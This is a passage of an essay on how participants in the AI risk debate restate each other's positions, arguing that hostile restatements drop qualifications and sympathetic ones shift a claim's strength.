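The commenter mentioned the alternative of funding reasonable sceptics to engage with the arguments in much more depth. This costs more than a steelman, but the sceptic decides what the improved objection is and can also conclude that the original was fine. When nobody will pay for that, a concerned person can still build the best objection for private use without condescending to anyone. The exercise becomes insulting when she tells the sceptic that he would make this objection if he knew more.

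### Which way the restatements moved

Opponents on both sides restated positions as more certain than they were. Amodei and some reviewers described the views of people concerned about AI risk as closer to a 100% chance of catastrophe, and Alexander described Cowen's as closer to 0%. In both cases the restatement dropped a qualification, such as "if nobody stops it" or "compared with the alternatives," which made the position easier to refute.

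Sympathetic restatements vary more. People who wanted to make the case for catastrophe sound reasonable usually lowered the probability, as the FRI sceptics did when they summarised it as a case for caution. Some admirers of the "normal technology" view misread it as saying that AI was overhyped, and thought GPT-5 had proved it. They made the claim bolder, while Narayanan and Kapoor made it more modest by calling its core almost tautological.

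These cases are few, and most are known because somebody complained, but one difference between restating concerned people and restating sceptics may be general. A concerned person's claim sounds extreme, so a friendly listener tones it down. Sceptical claims such as "nobody knows" and "it will take decades" sound reassuring, so a listener who wants reassurance has no reason to restore the missing caveats. Someone restating a sceptic should therefore ask what the sceptic still worries about. Narayanan and Kapoor would list many worries, starting with inequality and the concentration of power.
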